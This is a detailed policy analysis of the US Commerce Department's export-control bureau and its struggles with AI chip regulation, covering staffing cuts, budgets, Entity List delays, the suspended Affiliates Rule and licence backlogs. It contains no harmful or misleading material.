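The separate figure for BIS is similar. The bureau had lost 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg News story published by Transport Topics in spring 2026 that used data from the government's personnel office. That percentage is consistent with GAO's audit, which showed 52 of BIS's 585 positions vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. BIS therefore had 533 employees at that point, and losing 101 would have left about 430.

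| Group | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 2025 | 21.0% | Departures, as a share of average staff |
| Commerce Department, 2025 | 13.8% | Net fall in staff |
| BIS, 2024 to spring 2026 | 19% | Net fall in staff |
| Export Administration, 2024 to spring 2026 | Nearly 20% | Departures, as a share of 218 positions |

BIS therefore shrank proportionally more than its parent department. Its decline was not unusual within the government, however. GAO reported that most of the major agencies it surveyed shrank by more than 10%, and several by more than 30%.

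The last row of the table comes from Bloomberg's review of LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews, so it is less certain than the others. The review found that ten of the 12 most senior jobs in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025, and that some had been held by three different people. At least 15 licensing officers had left, as had the director in charge of semiconductor licensing. Nine of the senior officials who left had worked at BIS for ten years or more, under administrations of both parties. An office that worked with allies on controls had no staff left, and about half of the roughly 85 people in the supply chain office had left. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled employees unwilling to change how they worked under the new administration.

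BIS processed 30,500 license applications in fiscal 2025, according to the annual report that Warren quotes. If nobody had replaced the people who left Export Administration, that would be about 175 for each person remaining, almost the same as in 2023. But the per-person figure leaves out applications that were still waiting, and it counts an official in the first month on the job the same as one with ten years' experience.

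These losses came mostly from decisions about the federal workforce in general, including incentives to resign and a hiring freeze, so they do not look like ordinary understaffing, in which the work grows and the budget does not. The presidential order on hiring exempts national security positions, so the administration was presumably free to replace licensing officers.

### Budgets for 2026 and 2027

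While BIS was losing staff, the administration asked Congress to increase its budget by 59%, to $303 million, for fiscal 2026 and to fund 830 positions. House appropriators offered the full amount (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), but the Senate committee approved only $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). BIS ended up with $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). That was a 23% increase, about two fifths of the increase requested.

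The administration asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*). The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the spending bill by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026).

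Most of the money in both requests was for enforcement. In its 2026 request, BIS sought $106 million and 226 positions for Export Enforcement, and $6 million and 19 positions for Export Administration. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, presented the next request to Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). Enforcement would grow from $122 million to $301 million and from 299 positions to 669, including more officials overseas. Export Administration would get 38 positions and $11.7 million, plus $20 million for tariff investigations. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* describes the increase as focused almost entirely on enforcement rather than licensing support.

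The split favors enforcement even more than it appears to, because the Export Administration positions are also meant to support enforcement. They are for engineers who decide whether a suspect shipment needed a license, help investigators get warrants, and testify in court. Neither request included more officers to process ordinary applications. For 2026, BIS said it would remove unnecessary license requirements and move staff to the riskiest transactions. That could work if the number of applications falls, but the November 2026 rule tends to increase the number for AI chips because it requires licenses for sales to five more countries.

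The argument for putting enforcement first is that its agents are overloaded. BIS's 2026 budget request gives their average caseload as 26 in one place and 23 in another, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work. BIS proposed adding 193 agents to the roughly 150 it had, and expected this to lower the average to about 6 to 10. Dividing the existing cases among the larger staff would give each agent about 10 if the starting average was 23, or more than 11 if it was 26. Both figures assume that the new agents would not open new cases, which seems unlikely because each existing agent also had 19 leads waiting.

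Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in April 2026 that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS calculates that each agent has brought in an average of $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012, far more than the $470,000 or so that each new enforcement position would have cost under the 2026 request. But a few very large cases raise the average, especially the $1.19 billion penalty against the Chinese telecom company ZTE in 2018, and the totals vary widely from year to year. In fiscal 2024, civil penalties and criminal fines totaled roughly $11.5 million, less than $80,000 per agent. Kessler puts BIS's penalties at $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. Fines are also a poor measure of success against chip smuggling, since large penalties tend to come from established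 companies such as Bosch and Cadence.

### Engineers and new recruits

Even a well-funded enforcement arm depends on a small number of technical experts. In 2025 Export Administration had 33 technical staff making license rulings for about 150 criminal investigators, or one for every 4.5 investigators. BIS said 19 more technical staff would keep the ratio similar after it hired 193 agents. By its own numbers, the ratio would have worsened to one for every 6.6, and keeping it steady would have taken about 42 more technical staff. The 2027 request has the same weakness, with 38 engineers for 290 new agents.

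The shortage matters more for AI chips than for most goods. To prove a violation, the government has to show that the item met the technical definition, and a defense lawyer can dispute the TPP calculation or argue that a server contained a different chip. One engineer can prepare that evidence for several cases but can't testify at two trials on the same day. Agencies also need this kind of knowledge to write new rules and to judge whether an applicant's specifications make sense.

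BIS can borrow expertise from outside. Its technical advisory committees bring in people from industry, universities and government, and a Senate bill from June 2026 would add more (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). Such committees are useful for choosing technical thresholds but less suited to individual cases, where the people who know most about a chip may work for its manufacturer or a competitor. They also take time to set up. BIS called for members of its emerging technology committee in August 2018, and the committee first met in May 2020.

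Recruiting is slow too. BIS's 2026 request assumed that it could fill its new enforcement positions after about three months on average. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* records that Congress did not finish the spending bill until January 15, 2026, three and a half months into the fiscal year. BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July. Filling all 1,077 positions in the 2027 request would have meant adding about 645 people to the staff of spring 2026, more than the bureau then employed. It had added fewer than 200 positions over the previous decade.

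New staff also need time to become useful. Neither GAO's audit nor the 2026 request gives a training time for licensing officers. Federal probation periods, generally one or two years depending on the job, are a loose guide to how long the government takes to assess a new employee. Even two years may be too short for a specialist in AI chips, who has to learn the products, the regulations and how buyers conceal who they are. Experienced colleagues normally have to teach much of this, and many of them have left.

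Probationary staff are also easier to dismiss and more likely to leave. Across the Commerce Department, 28.1% of them left in 2025, compared with 21.0% of all staff. A bureau that replaces experienced staff with new hires may therefore have to fill the same position more than once.

Losing experienced staff also affects exporters, because those officials answer their questions. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) observes that Commerce is now putting more weight on enforcement and engaging less with industry. This may save officials' time at first, but a company that cannot get an answer about a complicated rule is more likely to file a poor application or break the rule by accident, and both create work for BIS later.

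### Britain and Germany

Britain and Germany divide the work differently, so simple staff comparisons are misleading. In Britain, officials from the trade, foreign and defence ministries license military and dual-use goods through the Export Control Joint Unit, while the customs service handles enforcement. Germany's licensing agency, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), also distributes energy subsidies, so its total headcount is a poor measure of its export control staffing. German customs investigators and prosecutors pursue violations. The closest American counterpart to either licensing operation is Export Administration, which has 218 positions, rather than BIS as a whole.

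Caseloads are hard to compare for a similar reason. Both countries widely use general licenses, which let a company export many times under one set of conditions. A count of individual applications therefore leaves out much of the trade, including some that officials still have to audit.

Britain's export control unit has long published a target of deciding 70% of standard individual applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60. BIS took an average of 38 days in fiscal 2023. These figures are not directly comparable, because a few very slow cases can raise an average even when most applicants get a quick answer. The British format is more useful to an exporter because it shows how long a typical case should take and how long a difficult one might.

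BIS also has a wider job. British and German officials mostly license goods leaving their own territory, while BIS has to license many foreign-made goods as well.

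## Keeping rules and blacklists up to date

Rules on AI chips go out of date quickly. A chipmaker can design a new product just below a performance limit, and a blacklisted company can register a new one under another name. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to notice each change, get other departments to agree on a response and publish an amendment. In 2025, for example, BIS restricted Nvidia's H20, which companies could previously sell to China without a license, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on the H200, a more powerful chip. A ban on sales to North Korea needs much less of this work because its target stays the same.

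### How a company gets on the Entity List

BIS created the Entity List in 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and has since widened the grounds for listing. The End-User Review Committee decides whom to add. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and sometimes the Treasury. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, as BIS explained in the Federal Register in September 2025.

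BIS then publishes a rule naming the company, the items that need a license and the policy for reviewing applications. It does not have to ask for public comment first. Until BIS publishes the rule, the committee's vote has no legal effect on exporters.

For most of the list's history, an entry covered only the named company and its branches in the same country. A subsidiary that was a separate legal entity was free to buy unless BIS listed it too. The same was true of a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia, unless the seller had information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company. BIS therefore had to keep finding and adding companies connected to those it had already listed. In 2014 it listed a Pakistani organization that buys for the country's weapons programs, and ten years later it was still adding the organization's front companies and purchasing agents, Export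 Compliance Daily reported.

### Additions since 2022

| Period | Additions to the Entity List |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 463 |
| 2023 | 465 |
| March to October 2025 | 143 |
| October 10, 2025 to July 29, 2026 | 0 |
| November 25, 2026 | 7 |

The 2022 and 2023 figures and the long gap come from Senator Warren's July 2026 letter. In one question, she refers to four additions in 2026, but these were four Federal Register notices. Miller & Chevalier counted the 143 additions in 2025. BIS's figure is 142, perhaps because it removed one company that November.

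In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the committee had approved blacklisting more than 100 companies, but Commerce had not published the additions. The companies included the AI developer DeepSeek and China's largest memory chipmaker, CXMT. One source said that at least 75 were Chinese companies working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Another said that officials had identified dozens of Chinese companies in 2025 for selling restricted Nvidia chips to universities in China, and that BIS had not listed them either.

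Several anonymous sources told Reuters that Under Secretary Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about why it had stopped listing them, but said it used many tools, including the Entity List, every day.

Staff losses are a poor explanation for these unpublished listings. Officials had already done the time-consuming work of researching the companies and persuading the committee, so BIS only had to draft and publish a notice. The 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 could account for a few weeks of the delay, but not for nine months. A smaller staff may still have found fewer new candidates, which would not show up in a count of companies already approved.

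Diplomacy can be a legitimate reason to delay listing a company. China dominates the supply of rare earth minerals, which American defense, car and chip companies need, and the law lets officials weigh foreign policy in listing decisions. Under the voting rules, any one department can normally block a company's removal from the list, so an official who wants to keep a concession available for Beijing also has good reason to hold back the listing.

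American suppliers bear part of the burden because they cannot see the committee's decisions. A supplier may know to be wary of DeepSeek, but it is unlikely to recognize a small trading company that the committee has approved for listing. For the most advanced AI chips, the damage is limited inside China because sales there need a license anyway. A listing adds more when the buyer is in a third country or when the goods are too ordinary to need a license otherwise.

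BIS had resumed adding companies to the Entity List by November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, and six others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. It cited a significant risk that they would divert AI chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that they had done so. Investigators had opened their inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS listed the company 17 months later. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but by then officials had already inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive.

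BIS describes its priorities differently from its critics. In its annual report, it puts penalties and prosecutions first and points to 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024. It also says it tightened the existing list. The Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for sales to listed companies, most of them for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, while BIS granted 16 between April and December 2025. Per quarter, the number fell from about 130 to about five. BIS also takes credit for opening more tariff investigations than any previous administration.

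The drop in licenses tightens controls on companies already on the list, but not on companies that BIS has not listed. Prosecutions cannot fully replace new listings, because they usually punish a sale after it happens, whereas BIS warns every supplier in advance when it lists a company.

### The Affiliates Rule

In September 2025, BIS tried to reduce the work of keeping the list up to date by issuing the Affiliates Rule. Under the rule, any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed parties automatically faces the same restrictions as its owners. BIS said it had been spending substantial effort finding and listing new subsidiaries, and that listed companies could always create more. The Treasury Department had used a 50% test for financial sanctions for years.

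The formula adds up the stakes of different listed owners, and the restriction passes from one company to the next. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35% of Company C and another owns 15%. Company C is restricted because those stakes total 50%, and Company D is restricted because C owns half of it. The two listed companies' combined economic interest in D is only 25%, so an exporter that looked only at their share of the profits would wrongly conclude that D is unrestricted. It has to trace each layer of ownership separately.

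In the Megaspeed case, BIS named companies in three countries one at a time. If the formula had been in force, one entry for the parent would have covered every subsidiary it owned at least half of, including any it set up later. Someone would still have had to investigate the parent and list it.

Much of the work would have moved to exporters. Before the rule, a company could compare its customers' names with the government's screening list. BIS acknowledged that this list would no longer be complete, because it would omit the unlisted subsidiaries. Exporters would have had to investigate ownership themselves or pay a data vendor to do it. They would also have faced strict liability, so BIS could have penalized a sale even if the seller had not known who owned the buyer.

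Suppose a server seller learns that a listed company owns 40% of a customer in Singapore and an investment fund owns another 20%. If listed parties own at least half of the fund, the total is 60% and the customer is restricted. If they own less, the total is 40% and the formula does not apply, although BIS would still treat the large minority stake as a warning sign. The fund may have no reason to tell the seller who owns it, but a seller who cannot find out has to resolve the question or apply for a license, unless an exception is available.

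BIS expected the rule to add little to its own work. Its estimates for the parts of the rule add up to 260 more license applications a year (less than 1% of the number it processed in 2025) and about 35 requests for exemption. These numbers leave out ownership searches that don't lead to an application, as most probably don't. BIS argued that many exporters already did such searches to comply with Treasury's sanctions. That is plausible for banks and large manufacturers, but less so for small distributors of computer parts.

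The formula also has an obvious gap, because a listed company can cut its stake in an affiliate to 49% or put the shares in a friend's name. BIS kept the power to list such affiliates individually and asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. The formula would therefore have reduced the work of keeping the list up to date, but not ended it.

BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, after six weeks, before it could find out how well the rule worked. The law firm Blank Rome links the suspension to talks in South Korea between Presidents Trump and Xi, after which China paused new restrictions on rare earth exports. The suspension coincided with the halt in new listings, so for months a listed Chinese company could set up a subsidiary abroad that neither the formula nor a new entry would cover.

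The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, and the rule would then have returned automatically. Four days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule on hold until January 10, 2027. The notice gives no reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated the extension as part of the trade truce, and the timing supports that reading. On November 9, China also extended the suspension of its export controls on 16 American organizations by two months, citing the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

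A lack of staff cannot explain this sequence, since BIS had already written the rule and twice had to do extra work to keep it from applying. Exporters also have to decide whether to pay for ownership data without knowing whether the rule will return in January or be suspended again.

### A rule neither enforced nor repealed

BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 through a press release, which does not change the regulations. The rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, and exporters had to work out which parts still mattered.

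One very important license requirement, dating from November 2023, covered sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule moved it from § 744.23 of the regulations to § 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide system. When BIS said it would not enforce the new system, it was unclear whether the older requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring explain.

For a year, then, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia could at least argue that it needed no license. On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS said in guidance that the license requirement had applied all along. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a dispute inside the administration that week over whether its policy had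 accidentally let Chinese subsidiaries buy Nvidia's best chips. Tech Times puts the gap at about 18 months, but only a little over 12 months passed between the press release and the guidance.

BIS has the better legal argument, because the requirement never left the regulations and a press release cannot repeal it. BIS had also given exporters a strong hint in January 2026, when its Federal Register rule on H200-class chips kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. That presumption would have made little sense if those subsidiaries needed no license.

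But the exporters' confusion was reasonable, because the requirement was now in a part of the regulations that BIS had said it would not enforce. Even some officials were apparently unsure. BIS issued the guidance in response to questions from industry, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Such confusion could also weaken later criminal prosecutions, because the government has to prove that the seller broke the law willfully.

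The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that, until further notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they had already received without the required license. The number of chips that reached Chinese subsidiaries that year is not publicly known. On June 17, BIS clarified in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered the ".z" codes.

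The formal repeal came on November 19, 2026, as part of the rule on remote access, though BIS had planned to finish by the end of September. Lack of capacity may explain more here than for the Entity List. BIS had promised a replacement. Designing one takes people who understand both chips and the regulations, but the director of semiconductor licensing and many experienced colleagues had left.

Even so, BIS could have prevented the confusion over subsidiaries without a replacement, either by moving one requirement back to its old section or by issuing the guidance of May 2026 a year earlier. It found time in those 18 months to relax the rules on firearms, some drones and the H200. Officials may have thought that a partial repeal would commit them too early, or they may have missed the problem. In either case, a larger staff would have helped only if someone had noticed the gap and had the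 authority to close it.

### The authors of the November 2026 rule

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November 2026 rule, it said that Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and written it, but did not explain why the bureau's own staff had not done so.

Senior officials may have concluded that BIS no longer had enough people to draft a complicated rule quickly. They may also have wanted to take the decision away from BIS's leadership. According to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille 2026), the rule was the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, so there was political pressure to act fast. Treasury was a sensible choice in one respect, since its sanctions staff have long experience with ownership tests.

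The government can borrow people to draft a rule, but BIS has to apply it afterwards. Its officials will decide questions such as what counts as a headquarters or when a data center's sites are linked, and exporters will want answers before they ship. In fiscal 2025, BIS's exporter services office responded to 35,516 phone calls and emails, about 15% more than the year before. The same office will take questions about the November rule, and its staff may have to ask Treasury or the White House what the drafters meant.

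## Licence review and backlogs

When the California company applies for a license to send its 100 AI servers to Malaysia, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* gives officials 90 calendar days from when the bureau registers the application to decide the case or refer it to the president. The company may still wait much longer without anyone breaking the rules.

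### The 90-day timetable

Suppose BIS registers the application on January 4, 2027. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from a research institute in Washington, summarizes the main stages:

1. BIS has nine days for its first review, so by January 13 it should refer the case to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.
2. The departments have 30 days to make their recommendations, which takes the case to February 12. If a department misses that deadline, BIS can assume that it has no objection.
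3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, which includes officials from all four.
4. If that does not settle the matter, a department can take the case to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy.
5. By April 4, the 90th day, the departments must have resolved the case or sent it to the president.

Appeals have short deadlines. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the Advisory Committee had 11 days to decide a case. A department that still disagreed then had five days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, as chair of a higher review board.

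The clock stops while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question. It can also stop during a pre-license check, while a foreign government prepares assurances about how the goods will be used, or when the applicant agrees to a delay. If BIS asks who owns the Malaysian operator's largest tenant, the seller needs 25 days to find out, and a visit to the data center then takes another 30 days, the deadline moves from April 4 to May 29. These pauses probably delay AI chip applications more than most, because the rules depend heavily on ownership and remote customers.

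If BIS misses the deadline, the application is not automatically approved, so an official who is unsure about a case has little reason to hurry.

### Average waits and the size of the queue

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023, 60 days in calendar 2024 and 62 days in calendar 2025. The last two figures come from its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*, which gives processing times by calendar year. BIS also processed about a fifth fewer applications, down from 37,943 in fiscal 2023 to about 30,500 in calendar 2025.

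BIS notes that the 62-day average is well below the 90-day benchmark. But the 90-day limit applies to each application, so many could be late even when the average is below it. If three quarters of the 2025 applications had taken 33 days and the rest 150, the average would still have been about 62 days, but more than 7,600 applications would have exceeded the limit.

The annual report does not give the number of applications waiting, but Little's law, a result from queueing theory, allows a rough estimate. In a stable queue,

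pending cases = arrival rate × average waiting time.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Calendar 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications processed per day | 104 | 83.6 |
| Average wait in days | 38 | 62 |
| Estimated pending cases | 3,950 | 5,200 |

By this estimate the queue grew by almost a third while BIS processed fewer applications.

The calculation assumes that BIS receives applications about as fast as it finishes them, so that the number finished can be used in place of the number received. It also assumes that the published average covers every outcome, including applications returned without action, and every day the applicant waits. If BIS leaves out days when the clock is stopped, the real queue is longer than calculated.

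The steady-state assumption is doubtful for 2025. According to Transport Topics, people familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that it processed roughly 25% fewer licenses that year and received 15% fewer applications. If both figures are right, and BIS kept up with new applications in 2024, it received about 34,600 applications in 2025 and processed about 30,500. The queue would then have grown by about 4,100, so the estimate of 5,200 is probably too low for the end of 2025.

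BIS also calculates its average processing time only from applications it has finished. Suppose ten companies apply on January 2, and BIS decides nine of the cases in 40 days and sets the tenth aside. At the end of December, the average is 40 days because the application that has waited almost a year is not counted. If BIS decides it the following May, after 500 days, the average for all ten rises to 86 days. The long wait will also appear in the second year's figures, even if BIS is working faster by then. An agency can therefore report a shorter average by leaving its hardest cases undecided than by clearing its old backlog.

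Britain processed 15,464 standard individual applications in 2024, 60% of them within 20 working days, according to its *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024*. That was up from 52% in 2023 but below the 70% target. To cover unfinished cases as well, either government would have to publish the number and age of applications pending on a given date.

American law requires less. The U.S. Code's *§ 4824. Annual report to Congress* requires a description of processing times by December 31 each year, which a single average satisfies. The fiscal 2025 report mentions an indictment from March 2026, so BIS published it at least two months late.

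### Two surveys of exporters

Technology companies report much longer waits than the official average. CSIS surveyed exporters between January and March 2026 through three industry associations representing chipmakers, chip equipment makers and information technology companies. Of the 41 companies that started the survey, 31 gave substantive answers. Nearly all had more than 500 employees, and about two thirds were in the semiconductor industry.

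Of the companies that answered the question on review times, 56% reported an average of more than 180 days. A third reported an average of at least 300 days, and 22% reported one within the legal limit. These percentages fit a total of 27 answers, so the 56% would be 15 companies.

CSIS acknowledges that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and that it could not verify respondents' answers. The associations' members also have an interest in looser licensing. The survey counts every company equally, whether it filed three applications or 300, while BIS's average gives each application the same weight.

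The survey and the official average could still both be accurate. Between fiscal 2018 and 2022, about 13% of applications (24,048 of 189,814) were for exports to China, according to an audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (2024). In the CSIS survey, companies that named China as a primary market reported a median review time of 210 days. If 13% of the applications in 2025 took an average of 210 days, the rest would have needed to average only about 41 days for the overall average to be the official 62. Most exporters would then have waited about as long as in 2023.

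This calculation is crude, because it applies the median for 20 companies to every application for China. Delays also seem to have spread beyond China. The seven companies in the survey that did not list China as a primary market reported a median of 135 days. In the first half of 2025, chip companies waited an average of 76 days for licenses to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to industry data seen by Bloomberg. A person familiar with the bureau replied that chip exports to allies need a license only if the item could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, these applications were harder to review than one would expect for exports to allies.

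Zheng's *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* presents a flash survey that the US-China Business Council carried out in July 2026. The council represents American companies that do business in China and openly argues for faster licensing, and its survey had only 31 respondents. Two thirds of them had licenses that had been pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years. Most said that comparable applications took one to three months before the current administration.

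Its questions measure something different from an average, since a company with one stuck application and fifty quick ones would be among the two thirds. Slow applications are also overrepresented in any snapshot of pending cases, because one that takes 300 days is ten times as likely to be waiting on the day of the survey as one that takes 30. BIS's average has the opposite bias because it leaves out pending cases.

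The two surveys may also share some respondents, so the second may not independently confirm the first. They are still reasonable evidence that a number of large technology companies have waited many months, but they cannot show what happened to a typical applicant.

Companies complained that BIS was unresponsive as well as slow. Only 8% of those in the CSIS survey called it very responsive. Several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out the status of their applications, which smaller exporters are less able to do. Bloomberg's sources say Under Secretary Kessler tells companies to call him to get a license approved, which may help those companies but does not reduce the backlog.

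### Causes of the backlog

The official average for licence reviews had already risen from 38 to 60 days by 2024, before the staff losses, the change in leadership and the government shutdown. Most explanations for the delays concern 2025, so they don't account for this earlier rise.

More disputes between departments may explain part of the earlier rise. BIS told GAO that in 2023 it agreed to stop removing license conditions that broke its own guidance and to send those cases to the dispute process. It also said that escalating cases lengthens processing times. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but GAO does not report how many cases the change affected.

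Better screening may also have added questions. *BIS Touts Automated Screening Tool in Use Since October 2024* (Miller, 2025), a note from a freight company, reports that BIS began automatically checking foreign parties against government intelligence and then rejected or returned more applications. It screened 17,500 applications in less than six months, nearly its entire caseload. But BIS started using the tool in October 2024, too late to explain most of that year's increase.

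The effect of the 43-day shutdown is the easiest to estimate for 2025. If all work had stopped, about 5,200 pending applications would have waited an extra 43 days, and another 3,600 filed during the shutdown would have waited about half that on average. That averages about ten days for each of the year's 30,500 applications, although some of the delay would have shown up in the 2026 average instead. At its 2023 pace, BIS would also have processed about 4,500 fewer applications, which is 60% of the fall in output since 2023. These figures are upper limits, because BIS says only that the shutdown slowed reviews.

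The shutdown and the drop in applications could therefore explain most of the fall in output, but not the complaints from before October 2025. In June, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times*, a Microsoft trade lawyer said that licensing had "basically ground to a halt" over the previous six months. Another member of the same advisory committee had not seen a license issued since January. Tim Mooney, a BIS official, replied that licenses were moving but conceded that some were taking longer.

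Those months included a deliberate pause. Soon after taking office, the new administration told licensing officers to suspend all processing while it reviewed its policy. Officials lifted and reimposed the pause several times, and it was in effect in March. A larger staff would not have helped during those periods, but it would have helped clear the backlog afterwards.

Kessler's personal involvement is harder to assess. According to Bloomberg's sources, he insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and has a computer system for doing so. His predecessors rarely got involved in individual applications. BIS handles more than a hundred applications a day, and spending five minutes on each of a hundred would take him over eight hours. He presumably lets most of them through without close review, but a short delay for every application and a long one for a few would still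 add up. The person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that tighter control had not caused a backlog, and denied reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demands the final word.

Applications for China may face a separate hold. Several companies told CSIS that theirs seemed to be stuck at final approval until BIS's leadership set a policy. Their account is plausible because BIS held back Entity List additions during the same trade talks, although the companies cannot observe BIS's internal decisions, and sales to China may need more careful review anyway.

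Staff losses probably made these delays worse without being the main cause. If applications fell by 15% and Export Administration's staff by nearly 20%, applications per employee rose by only about 6%. But even a small staff shortage adds to the backlog for as long as it lasts, and the loss of chip specialists probably hurt chip exporters most. In the CSIS survey, companies complained that BIS took a long time to assign an officer to their case and had too few officials who understood chips.

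Knowing where applications get stuck would help separate these causes. A long wait for a licensing officer suggests that BIS has too few of them, while a long wait after the departments have agreed suggests that someone senior is holding the case. BIS could publish the average time at each stage without revealing anything about individual companies.

### Approvals of H200-class chips

In November 2026, Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release records on one group of applications for China. Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of these applications by July, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked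 to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000.

Approvals on 21 applications covered 879,868 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips from December 2025 onward, according to a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026, and reported in J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

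BIS approved about a quarter of the chips requested, but did not necessarily deny the rest. Some applications may still have been pending, and companies that expect BIS to cut their requests have a reason to ask for more than they need. In December 2025, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone.

These applications moved faster than many others for China. The summary covers just over five months, so BIS must have approved all 21 in that time. The median for companies in the CSIS survey that sell to China was seven months. The president had already decided to allow the sales, so BIS had less reason to wait for guidance. BIS seems able to handle a few very large and complicated applications fairly quickly when its leaders want it to. The approvals are weaker evidence about ordinary applications, which may have waited longer while experienced officials worked on these 21.

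All four companies named above are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but being listed does not by itself prohibit exports to them. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), some of the approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses.

BIS lists the licenses as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 by August, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026).

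By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and that China had strictly limited imports in favor of its own chips. For most of these chips, then, the obstacle was China's import policy, and a faster American license would have made no difference.

### Speed and the quality of review

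BIS says in its annual report that it ended the Biden administration's practice of "rubber-stamping" applications, and cites the fall in licenses for companies on the Entity List. Stricter review of those companies could be good policy, but it cannot explain much of the longer average wait. The Biden administration issued about 2,100 licenses for listed companies, or about 525 a year, which is equal to 1.4% of the applications processed in 2023. Even if each had taken an extra 300 days, the average wait would have risen by only about four days.

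Some Republicans in Congress had long complained about these approvals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies* criticized BIS for approving more than $23 billion in licenses for blacklisted Chinese companies. But high approval figures do not prove careless review. BIS and export lawyers told Export Compliance Daily that many companies don't apply if they expect a denial. The dollar values are also the exporters' own estimates.

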